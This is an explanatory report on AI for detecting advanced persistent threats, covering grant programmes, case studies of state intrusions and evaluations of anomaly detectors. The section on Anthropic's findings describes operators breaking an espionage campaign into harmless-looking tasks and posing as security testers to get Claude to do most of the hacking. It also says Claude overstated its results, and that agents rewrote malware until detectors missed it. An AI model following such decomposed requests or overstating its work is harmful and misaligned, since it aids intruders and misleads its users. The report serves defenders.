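# AI for detecting and responding to advanced persistent threats

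## What are advanced persistent threats, and what did OpenAI ask researchers to improve?

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and well-resourced intruder, usually working for a state, that breaks into a chosen computer network and keeps hidden access to it for months or years. Security companies also use the term for the groups behind such intrusions, and they number some of these groups. APT1, for example, is their label for a unit of the Chinese army. Colonel Greg Rattray of the US Air Force is usually credited with coining the phrase in 2006. In March 2025, OpenAI invited researchers to apply for grants to improve APT detection and response.

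American agencies use the definition published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and each of the three words has a fairly exact counterpart in NIST's *advanced persistent threat* entry. "Advanced" refers to the attackers' expertise and money, and to their ability to combine hacking with deception or physical access. But an APT may well start with an ordinary phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password, and keep its better tools in reserve.

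"Persistent" means that the intruder pursues the same objective over a long period, adapts when defenders resist, and keeps up as much contact with the network as the objective requires. This may mean weeks with only a brief check that the way in still works. "Threat" means that people with a purpose are behind the intrusion. They may want to steal information continually, disrupt an organisation's work, or only get into position to do so later. Intruders preparing for future sabotage do no noticeable damage while they get into position.

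Ransomware gangs, by contrast, encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, so they eventually have to announce themselves. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, the attackers themselves informed the victim in 44% of its ransomware cases in 2025. Criminals are also getting faster. Often one group breaks in and hands its access to another, and the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes criminals and spies as moving apart, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking extreme persistence. A company may have months to detect an APT, more time than it has with a ransomware gang, but it does not know that there is anything to look for.

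### One intrusion and the records it leaves

Telemetry means the records that computers, networks and cloud services keep of what happens on them. People and AI systems both depend on it to detect intruders. A hypothetical case illustrates the traces an intruder leaves in telemetry. A foreign navy wants the drawings of a company that designs ship propellers.

The intruders enter through the company's VPN gateway, the device at the edge of the network that lets staff connect from home. They exploit a flaw that the maker hasn't patched yet. (Exploits were the most common way in among Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 32%.) The gateway logs a strange request and perhaps a crash. It has little storage and soon overwrites that log, so the record is lost unless the company sends a copy elsewhere.

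Next, the intruders establish a foothold by loading a backdoor, a small program that lets them return, into the gateway's memory. The company runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) on its laptops and servers. This software records a computer's activity, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate the machine. Gateways generally cannot run EDR, so nothing on the device raises an alarm. But the backdoor has to contact the intruders' server, and the company's firewall records a short encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address every few hours. A restart would clear the memory, so the intruders also alter the gateway's start-up files to reload the backdoor. This is a persistence mechanism, a change that lets access survive a restart or a password change.

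The intruders move from the gateway to other machines. Some passwords cross the gateway unencrypted, and the intruders copy them using the device's own traffic-recording function, a method Kutscher reports from real espionage cases. One password belongs to a system administrator, and they use it to log in to a file server. The company's directory service, which checks every login, records a successful login by a genuine administrator, and EDR on the server records the commands that follow. Neither record contains anything malicious in itself.

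Collection takes three weeks. The intruders read through folders, choose what they want, and pack the drawings into a compressed archive. EDR shows an archiving program opening 4,000 files at three in the morning. The file server also has a list of those files if file-access logging was switched on. Finally, the intruders upload the archive in small pieces to a commercial cloud-storage service that the staff also use. The firewall records the destination and volume of the uploads, but not their contents.

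So every step leaves a record, but the records sit in different systems, and each could have an innocent explanation. For example, the administrator might have been making a backup. An investigator has to connect a gateway crash in March with a login in April and an upload in May, which is possible only if the March log still exists.

### Known traces and unusual behaviour

The older way to find intruders is to look for patterns and traces seen before. A signature is a pattern, such as a run of bytes, that security software looks for in files or network traffic. An indicator of compromise is a known trace of an attack, such as the address of a server the same group used elsewhere or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents). Matching is fast and takes little computing power. The analyst can also see immediately what an alert is about, and harmless files almost never share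 a fingerprint with a known backdoor.

This method would probably find nothing at the propeller company. Changing a single byte of a file gives it a new fingerprint, and a well-funded group can build a new backdoor and rent a new server for each victim. The stolen password isn't malware, so it has no fingerprint to match. Indicators become useful after one victim finds the intrusion and publishes them, because other companies can then search their old logs for matches.

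Anomaly detection software learns what normal activity looks like at a company and flags departures from it, so it doesn't depend on evidence from an earlier victim. It could flag the administrator's account logging in from the gateway for the first time, or the sudden reading of 4,000 files. Kutscher recommends this approach because attackers change their servers so quickly and write custom malware that exists only in memory. He suggests watching for unauthorised access to edge devices and unusual bulk requests to cloud services. The approach also raises false alarms, because employees do things for the first time every day too.

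### From an alert to a clean network

In triage, an analyst decides whether an alert deserves attention and how urgently. Investigation establishes what the intruders did and which machines and accounts they control. Containment cuts off their access, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Remediation removes everything they left and closes the way they got in, and recovery returns the systems to normal use. NIST's *Incident Response* page groups these stages under Detect, Respond and Recover. In *Updated NIST Incident Response Guidance SP 800-61 Rev. 3*, a guide by the software vendor Tandem, Detect includes analysis, and Respond consists of containment and the removal of the intruder.

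It is hard to decide when to act against an APT. When ransomware is spreading, it makes sense to disconnect machines at once. But if the propeller company isolates its file server on the first night, the intruders learn that somebody has noticed them while they still control the gateway. They can go quiet and come back with another stolen password. If the company waits until it has found every foothold, the theft continues in the meantime. Responders often accept some delay so that they can close all the known routes together. The response then depends heavily on the investigation, because a missed backdoor can let the intruders back in. Kutscher notes that backdoors on network devices routinely survive standard clean-up and restarts.

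"Detection and response" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A tool that sorts alerts faster saves analysts time, but it may not help them determine whether they have removed every backdoor.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. Mandiant puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The overall median has fallen a lot since 2015, when it was 146 days according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Some of that fall probably comes from the growth of ransomware, because gangs reveal themselves when they demand money.

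Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. An outside body told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a median of 25 days before discovery when the news came from outside, compared with about nine days when the organisation found the evidence itself.

These figures cover only the cases that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out victims who never found out or who called someone else. The real median dwell time for espionage is probably longer than 122 days, because nobody can calculate the dwell time of an intruder who is still hidden. The 52% covers all kinds of intrusions, so it isn't the share of spies that companies catch on their own.

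Even if the 122-day figure is accurate, it is a problem because companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. In at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases, a company with that policy would have deleted the record of the break-in before anyone detected the intruder. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies plant on network devices, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Better AI cannot make up for this because it cannot analyse deleted logs.

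### OpenAI's grant programme

OpenAI began funding outside security research in 2023. In its launch announcement, *Cybersecurity Grant Program*, the company set aside $1 million for grants in increments of $10,000, given as money or API credits (prepaid use of its models). It excluded offensive security projects. Several of its sixteen suggested topics were relevant to intruders inside a network, including automatic triage, help with forensics, and decoy systems that trap attackers.

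A year later the company had received more than 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the funded projects, most of which concern the security of AI models or weaknesses in software. David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, was working on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In the project closest to APTs, Alvaro Cardenas's group at UC Santa Cruz set out to build agents that respond to network intruders on their own, and to compare agents based on large pretrained models with agents that learn by trial and error.

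On 26 March 2025 the company reported, in OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), that it had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, which is fewer than three in a hundred. It added microgrants, small awards of API credits for trying out an idea quickly, and named five priorities for new applications:

- software patching, meaning the use of AI to find and fix flaws;
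- model privacy, to stop models from exposing private training data;
- detection of and response to APTs;
- security integration, to make AI work more accurately and reliably with security tools;
- agentic security, to make AI agents more resistant to attack.

OpenAI's APT priority reads, in full, "Improving detection and response capabilities against advanced persistent threats." OpenAI attached no metric, dataset or target to it. The other priorities are just as short, but the gap matters more here because researchers must first decide what counts as an improvement, whereas someone working on patching can check whether the flaw is gone and the program still runs. For APTs, an improvement could mean catching more intrusions for the same number of false alarms, finding all of an intruder's footholds sooner, or saving analysts time. A small project can hardly use dwell time, which seems the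 natural measure, because that would take real intrusions and months of waiting.

Applicants also have to find their own data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asks them to describe their goals, method, preferred models, any dataset they will create, and what they could do at different funding levels. It tells them not to submit data that contains confidential or personal information, and it favours projects with a clear plan for sharing results publicly. Telemetry from a real victim is full of user names, file names and internal addresses. Researchers may be able to study it under an agreement with the victim but can rarely share it, so simulated attacks and existing public datasets are easier to use.

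As of December 2026, no funded project or publication under the APT priority appears to be public. The programme has turned towards software flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits and, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), asked for teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The same announcement opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that gives vetted users more freedom to use OpenAI's models for security work. A note reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* listing describes the programme's new focus as large-scale deployment of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first recipients as Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside code that software depends on, and the vulnerability researchers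 Calif and Trail of Bits.

OpenAI has since committed much larger sums through Daybreak, a scheme it started in May 2026 to give approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes Daybreak as a vulnerability research programme, although its basic tier also helps with analysing malware, which is part of many investigations. In September the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists analysing suspicious activity as one use, and the rest involve reviewing old code and finding, ranking and fixing weaknesses.

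That work is relevant to APTs because many intrusions begin with an exploit. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a patch was available, according to Help Net Security. AI may shorten that gap by finding flaws before attackers do. But once the propeller company's intruders have the administrator's password, fixing the original flaw in the gateway will not remove them.

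## How have state intrusions been found, and why did they stay hidden?

Since 2023, governments and companies have published accounts of several state intrusions, including how they were first noticed. Investigators link four of the five groups below to China and one to Russia. There is no public sign that the intruders used AI in the three older cases. In the other two, they used Claude, and its maker, Anthropic, found them.

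### Storm-0558 and a log that cost extra

In the spring of 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to study major incidents. Microsoft describes the group as based in China and focused on espionage, and the board accepted that description, relying on several sources.

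When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a short piece of data that shows later requests come from that user. Microsoft signs its tokens with a secret key so that its mail servers can recognise genuine ones. The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, it also worked for business and government mailboxes. The intruders could therefore forge tokens without needing any passwords. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

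A forged token looks like an ordinary login to a mail server. On 15 June 2023, the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day, a rule its staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The rule analysed a log of access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which the department happened to have bought.

The alerts were inconclusive because the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department ranked the event as moderate, but its analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or infected a computer, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. Microsoft had not detected the misuse of its own key, but only it had the records to identify most of the other victims.

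The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dates the first break-in to 15 May, but the board heard that it may have been earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. It suspects a link to the same group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network but has produced no specific evidence of one. If Microsoft is right, the group may have held the key for about two years before anyone saw it in use.

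### Volt Typhoon and the victim's own tools

Volt Typhoon seems more interested in being able to disrupt infrastructure than in spying. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI blamed the Chinese state for the group's intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined the warning. The American agencies have high confidence that the group is moving towards the systems that control physical equipment so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or a war. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

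The group usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or VPN device. It then "lives off the land", logging in as a real administrator and using the administrative tools already installed on the victim's systems. The staff run the same programs every day, so security software that looks for known malicious files finds very little. CISA also says the intruders prepare at length, studying the network, the key IT staff and the habits of ordinary users. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to set off alerts.

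Once inside, the intruders copy the directory service's database, which holds the scrambled passwords of all accounts, and then do very little. At one victim, they probably copied it from three servers over four years, which would have kept their stolen passwords current. They also delete selected log entries.

Evidence of the group came from several sources. Microsoft described it publicly in May 2023, and American agencies learned more as they helped victims respond. One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. According to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, the intruders were in its network from February to November 2023 and collected data on the systems that run the grid. The utility was already installing monitoring software from Dragos, an industrial security company, when the intrusion was discovered. The first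 warning may well have come from outside the utility, since a blog post by the security vendor CybelAngel, *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, mentions that the FBI called the utility's assistant general manager.

Publicity has not driven the group out. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, said that the group was still very active and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Lee thinks that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but that many water utilities will never have the skills to do so. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the claim, but American officials also said that any count of the victims was likely an underestimate. China denies any involvement.

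In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen revealed how Volt Typhoon had been hiding where its connections came from. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes "Silent Train", a relay system of hijacked devices that the group swapped rapidly and used to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The group reserved it for its most sensitive intrusions, according to *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built the network after an American crackdown, and the operation lasted three years. Because the relays change so quickly, a published list of their addresses soon goes out of date.

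### BRICKSTORM and devices without EDR

Volt Typhoon leaves few files to find. The groups that use BRICKSTORM install a backdoor, but on machines that cannot run EDR. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the intrusions to UNC5221, Google's label for a suspected Chinese group, and to closely related groups. From March 2025, Mandiant worked on cases at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies.

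The backdoor sits on network appliances and on VMware servers, each of which runs many virtual computers. Companies often leave such devices out of their inventories and don't send their logs to a central store. In at least two cases, the intruders used the VMware management server to copy a virtual computer that held important passwords. They took the files they wanted without switching the copy on, so its security software never ran. In one example, they deleted the copy within half an hour. The management server logged the copying and the deletion, so a company that collected and checked that log could have caught them.

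The intruders stayed for 393 days on average, but organisations usually keep logs for only 90 days, so Mandiant often could not determine how the intruders had got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs from network devices and virtualisation servers in central storage for much longer than 90 days.

Sharing indicators of compromise did not help much either. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control server address that the intruders had used against more than one victim. Some companies did find the backdoor by searching their backups with YARA rules, which are patterns that can describe features common to a whole family of malware. In several cases, the intruders had already deleted the backdoor from the live system, and only the backup still contained it. So a signature can stay useful for a long time if it describes something that the malware's authors don't change from one victim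 to the next.

Yoder and colleagues also recommend a simple check on network traffic. An appliance's management address should contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to the manufacturer. The firewall can record any other connections, even though the appliance has no EDR.

Discovery did not always end the intrusion. At one company, the intruders, who were evidently watching the response, installed another copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun. They set it to stay silent until a date months ahead, so an investigator who checked only for suspicious connections that week would have missed it.

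### Two operations that Anthropic found

In all three of these cases, the evidence came from victims, their suppliers or the networks in between. A company that provides an AI model can also find evidence in what its customers ask the model to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

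The operators gave Claude a target, and their own program divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps such as using a stolen password or taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and people worked for two to ten minutes.

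Anthropic says it detected the operation because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced and banned accounts, informed affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators also used AI, relying extensively on Claude to analyse the data. Anthropic does not say how long the group was inside any victim's network. It believes the group passed some of its access to other teams, and banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

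The report provides little technical evidence. It contains no indicators of compromise, so organisations that Anthropic did not contact cannot use it to search their own logs. It doesn't explain why Anthropic attributes the group to China, and it supports the 80 to 90% figure only with a general reference to request volumes and activity patterns, so outsiders have to take that figure on trust. The broad account is easier to believe, partly because it includes unflattering details about Anthropic's own product. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

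Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail in its account of an actor called GTG-20006. It names the actor's malware and points to a separate Microsoft report on one of the techniques. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic does not say how long the actor stayed in these networks or which signal led to its discovery.

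This actor used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it, and the actor then deployed the new version. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

Signatures have always worked partly by raising intruders' costs, because intruders must pay skilled programmers to write something new once security products recognise their malware. If agents can do the rewriting, a new signature costs intruders much less, while defenders still have to find and study each version. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the cost back to defenders, though it says only that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It has published no figures on how long a rewrite took or how often security products caught the new version. Some of the actor's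 malware also blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so that new signatures would never arrive.

Model providers are thus a useful extra place to detect intruders, but their view is limited. Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, and a group that runs a downloadable model on its own servers has no provider to notice it. Providers must also distinguish attackers from the many customers who are professional security testers, a difficulty that GTG-1002 exploited.

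### What the NCSC expects by 2028

In its November 2026 annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the GCHQ intelligence agency, judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber" for geopolitical ends by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC regards China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

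According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale, but unlikely to change what they want. The centre does not expect wholly new kinds of attack. In a speech previewed in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Richard Horne, the centre's head, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit far more long-tolerated weaknesses. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* mentions old technology with known flaws as a likely target by 2028.

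In the incidents that the NCSC handled in the year to August 2026, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords or deceiving staff. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through public-facing applications, phishing, valid accounts or remote services. Defenders face the same problem whether a person or an AI agent is using a valid account or remote service, except that an agent can try many more victims at once.

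A more serious example than GTG-1002 may already exist. Bosch (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, reported on 4 December 2026 that American officials believe hackers used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. The attribution to China is still only a suspicion.

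### Which failures a better model could fix

A better AI model would help least where telemetry is missing. BRICKSTORM's victims did not centrally record activity on some of their appliances, and in 2023 organisations without Microsoft's premium licence lacked the log that exposed Storm-0558. The remedy is to list devices, turn on their logging and collect the logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs by default and at no extra charge.

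Whether logs survive depends mostly on storage policy. Companies can keep logs longer and copy them to a separate system so that intruders such as Volt Typhoon cannot erase the only copy. AI can help indirectly by leading a company to the intruder within 90 days, while the record of the break-in still exists.

A better model could partly fix the problem of expiring signatures by studying a new sample and writing a matching pattern within minutes. But an intruder with similar AI can test each new version against security products before using it, while the defender sees that version only after its release. The intruder therefore still moves first, even if both sides get faster. Patterns that describe what a tool has to do are harder to evade. No matter how often GTG-20006 rebuilt its password stealer, the program still had to open the browser's password store.

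A better model could help most with activity that looks legitimate. The State Department had an alert that was consistent with normal use, and its analysts needed until 19 June, over a holiday weekend, to be sure that someone had broken into six accounts. A model could make the analysts' comparisons for every alert, including those at a small water utility that has nobody to read them. Yet Volt Typhoon chooses its accounts, tools and perhaps even its hours so that each record seems normal. Defenders must then look for combinations of records, such as an administrator's login from a firewall together with a copy of the password database that was not part of any backup job. Whether software can pick out such combinations depends on how often real staff produce them too.

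## Can anomaly detection pick out an intruder from normal activity?

Each record that Volt Typhoon leaves can look normal, so a detector has to judge how the records relate to each other. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to do this with provenance graphs, which record what each process on a computer read, wrote, started or contacted. Most of the recent detectors that use these graphs rely on anomaly detection. Their designers often report near-perfect results, but in independent tests the same systems have usually either missed most of the attack or flagged far more harmless activity than malicious.

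### A document, a script and a server

Suppose an employee opens an emailed document in a word processor, and the document starts a script. The computer logs four events: the word processor read the document, the word processor started the script, the script wrote a file to the disk, and the script sent data to the address of a server abroad. In the provenance graph, the two running programs, the document, the new file and the network connection are nodes. Each log entry is an edge, an arrow between two nodes labeled with a type and a time.

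Each of the four entries is ordinary by itself. Administrators' scripts write files and contact servers every day. This script is unusual because it came from a word processor that had just opened an emailed document, and the graph records that connection. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer made an early case for this approach in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018). They pointed out that a thief who collects documents must also send them somewhere, and that a graph records both steps as one chain even if each is allowed.

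An intruder is hard to pick out because there is so much normal activity. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) examined a simulated attack whose graph had 32.4 million edges. Only 3,119 of them, about one in ten thousand, belonged to the attack.

### How Kairos scores an event

Cheng and colleagues' detector, Kairos, trains only on normal activity. It predicts the type of each event from what happened before it. There are nine types: a process can start, close or clone another process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send or receive data over a network connection.

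Kairos first converts each node's name into a short list of numbers, so that files in the same folder get similar lists. It also keeps a "state" for every node, a list of 100 numbers that summarises the node's history and starts at zero. When a new event arrives, an encoder (a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph) combines the states of the two nodes involved with those of some of their neighbours. Its input excludes the new event. A decoder then turns the result into a probability for each of the nine event types. Afterwards, Kairos updates the two nodes' states to include the event.

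The event's score is its prediction error, which Cheng and colleagues call the reconstruction error (RE):

RE = CrossEntropy(P(eₜ), L(eₜ))

Here eₜ is the event at time t, P(eₜ) is the list of nine predicted probabilities, and L(eₜ) is a list with 1 for the type that actually occurred and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy is therefore minus the natural logarithm of the probability that Kairos gave to the actual type. If the script sent data and Kairos had given "send" a probability of 90%, the error is about 0.1. If the probability was 1%, the error is about 4.6.

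Staff also cause surprising events, so Kairos looks for surprising events that are connected. It divides time into 15-minute windows and marks events whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. It treats a node as suspicious if the node took part in a marked event and was rare in normal use. It measures rarity as ln(N / (Nᵥ + 1)), where N is the number of windows and Nᵥ is the number in which the node appeared.

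Kairos puts windows that share a suspicious node in the same queue, even if they are days apart. A window's score is the average error of its marked events, and a queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. A queue with one window that scores 3 has a score of 3, but a queue with three such windows has a score of 27. Kairos raises an alert when a queue's score passes a limit. This can help detect slow intruders, because the script's new file could link Monday's infection with Thursday's theft. Kairos also draws a small graph of the marked events for the analyst. For the attack with 32.4 million edges, that graph had only 29 edges.

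In Cheng and colleagues' own tests on eight datasets, Kairos flagged every window that contained part of an attack. In one dataset, it also flagged two harmless windows out of 218. But a window can contain thousands of events, so these figures are weak evidence of how precisely Kairos locates the attack within it. The method also assumes that no intruder is present while Kairos learns what is normal, which is risky for a network where a group may have been hiding for five years.

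### Why most flags are false when attacks are rare

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University, Tencent and Peking University tested Kairos and four other detectors on individual nodes. In one test, they installed a backdoor on an isolated Windows machine. The graph from that test had 44 attack nodes and 23,573 harmless ones. Kairos caught 42 of the attack nodes (95%) but also flagged 12% of the harmless ones.

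That 12% came to 2,821 harmless nodes. An analyst who picked one of the 2,863 flagged nodes at random would have had a 1.5% chance of finding part of the attack. This share is the detector's precision, and it follows from three numbers: the detection rate d, the false positive rate f, and the prevalence p, which is the share of all nodes that belong to the attack. Out of N nodes, the detector correctly flags N × p × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

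precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the sandbox, the proportion of attack nodes, p, was 44 out of 23,617, or 0.00186. The formula gives a precision of 0.00178 / (0.00178 + 0.1195), or about 1.5%. Catching the two attack nodes Kairos missed would barely change this, because false positives make up nearly all of the denominator. For half of its flags to be correct, Kairos would need a false positive rate of about 0.18% instead of 12%. Prevalence matters just as much. If the same 44 nodes had been among ten times as many harmless ones, precision would have dropped to about 0.15%.

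Orthrus, another of the five detectors, has a much stricter cut-off. On average over ten runs, it flagged about three harmless nodes and one of the 44 attack nodes. About a quarter of its flags were therefore correct, but it missed 98% of the attack nodes.

Yet Orthrus had the best AUC of the five, 0.97 compared with 0.94 for Kairos. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on the alert cut-off or on how rare attacks are, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still give an analyst almost no alerts or far too many.

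The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kairos. Xiao and colleagues got results for nodes by applying a cut-off to Kairos's scores for single events. They left out the step that links windows, and that step might have removed many of the false positives.

### Tests on real computers

The rest of the study used data from customers of two security services at a large technology company. One service covers about 5,000 Windows users and the other about 10,000 Linux users. Xiao and colleagues tested Magic, Flash and Nodlink as well as Kairos and Orthrus.

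A company would like to train a detector on one computer and use it on thousands. When the researchers trained the detectors on a real user's Windows computer and tested them in the Windows sandbox, the average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60. The user's computer had made network connections and downloaded files, so the attacker's connections and downloads no longer stood out. Training on Linux data lowered the average to 0.49, no better than chance. Training on Windows data and testing on Linux raised the average, but only from 0.51 to 0.64.

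The researchers also used two attacks they had found in customers' data. In one, criminals broke into more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, downloading their malware through the Tor anonymity network and disguising their commands with Base64 encoding. The other was closer to an APT. An intruder had been stealing information since before the company installed any detector, so the training data already included the theft. The average AUC was 0.61 for the mining attack and 0.57 for the theft.

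Nodlink was the exception, with an AUC above 0.9 in both cases. It analyzes the text of commands, and the encoded commands were unusual. It also caught nearly all of the thief's processes, because they were still rare compared with the rest of the training data. But it flagged about 1,500 harmless processes in the theft case and nearly 40,000 in the mining case.

Xiao and colleagues measured false alarms on a computer whose activity changed every day. They trained the detectors on one day and ran them on the following week, which contained no attack. Magic, Flash and Nodlink each flagged more than 23% of harmless items, while Kairos flagged less than 12% and Orthrus less than 1%. About half of the false positives from Magic and Flash were activities that appeared only rarely in the training data, such as a Windows process running over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others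 were new, such as a user downloading many pictures during an online meeting. Nodlink's false positives came mostly from changed file names, commands and addresses.

Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping flagged processes that behaved alike and dismissing any group with more than 20 members. There were a third as many groups as false positives, so an analyst who checked one process per group would have two thirds less work. But attacks can also produce many similar processes. Nodlink's 27,000 correct flags in the mining case came from only 112 distinct programs and other items, and a rule that dismisses large groups might discard such an attack. The researchers leave that problem to future research.

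Their data come from one company, which cannot share them, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They also found the attacks with a rule-based detector before choosing which to study. The results therefore don't measure how well anomaly detection finds intrusions that rules miss, which is where it should be most useful.

### A list of known programs

Some of the best results in the field may not require a neural network. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with a list of the program names and paths in the training data. The list flags any process whose name or path is new. The learned detectors were Orthrus, Magic, a simple one called Velox, and Theseus, which the researchers built. They tested all of them on the same four public datasets, with cut-offs chosen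 before the test.

The list had the highest F1 score on all four. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and it is close to zero if either one is.

| Dataset | List: precision | List: detection rate | List: F1 | Best learned detector: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 43% | 1% | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.3% | 4% | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) |
| Trace | 6% | 82% | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
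| Theia | 18% | 60% | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The list is a poor defence because it would flag none of the installed tools that Volt Typhoon uses if staff had also used them during the training period. Its success also shows a weakness in the tests, since a detector can do well on them by flagging new names without learning anything about behaviour.

On Theia, one learned detector, Theseus, did show an advantage. It ranked the attack processes far better than the other learned detectors did. With a cut-off 40% lower, its F1 would have been 0.62, more than twice the list's, and it would have flagged fewer harmless processes than the list. However, the researchers found that cut-off by trying several on the test data, which a company watching for an unknown intruder cannot do.

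Theia's records are also the most complete, with 87% of the names, paths, commands and addresses they could contain, compared with 24% to 53% in the other datasets. Guerra and colleagues think this explains the result, although the datasets also differ in their attacks and normal activity. If completeness is the reason, a company might gain more from recording full command lines than from buying a more elaborate detector.

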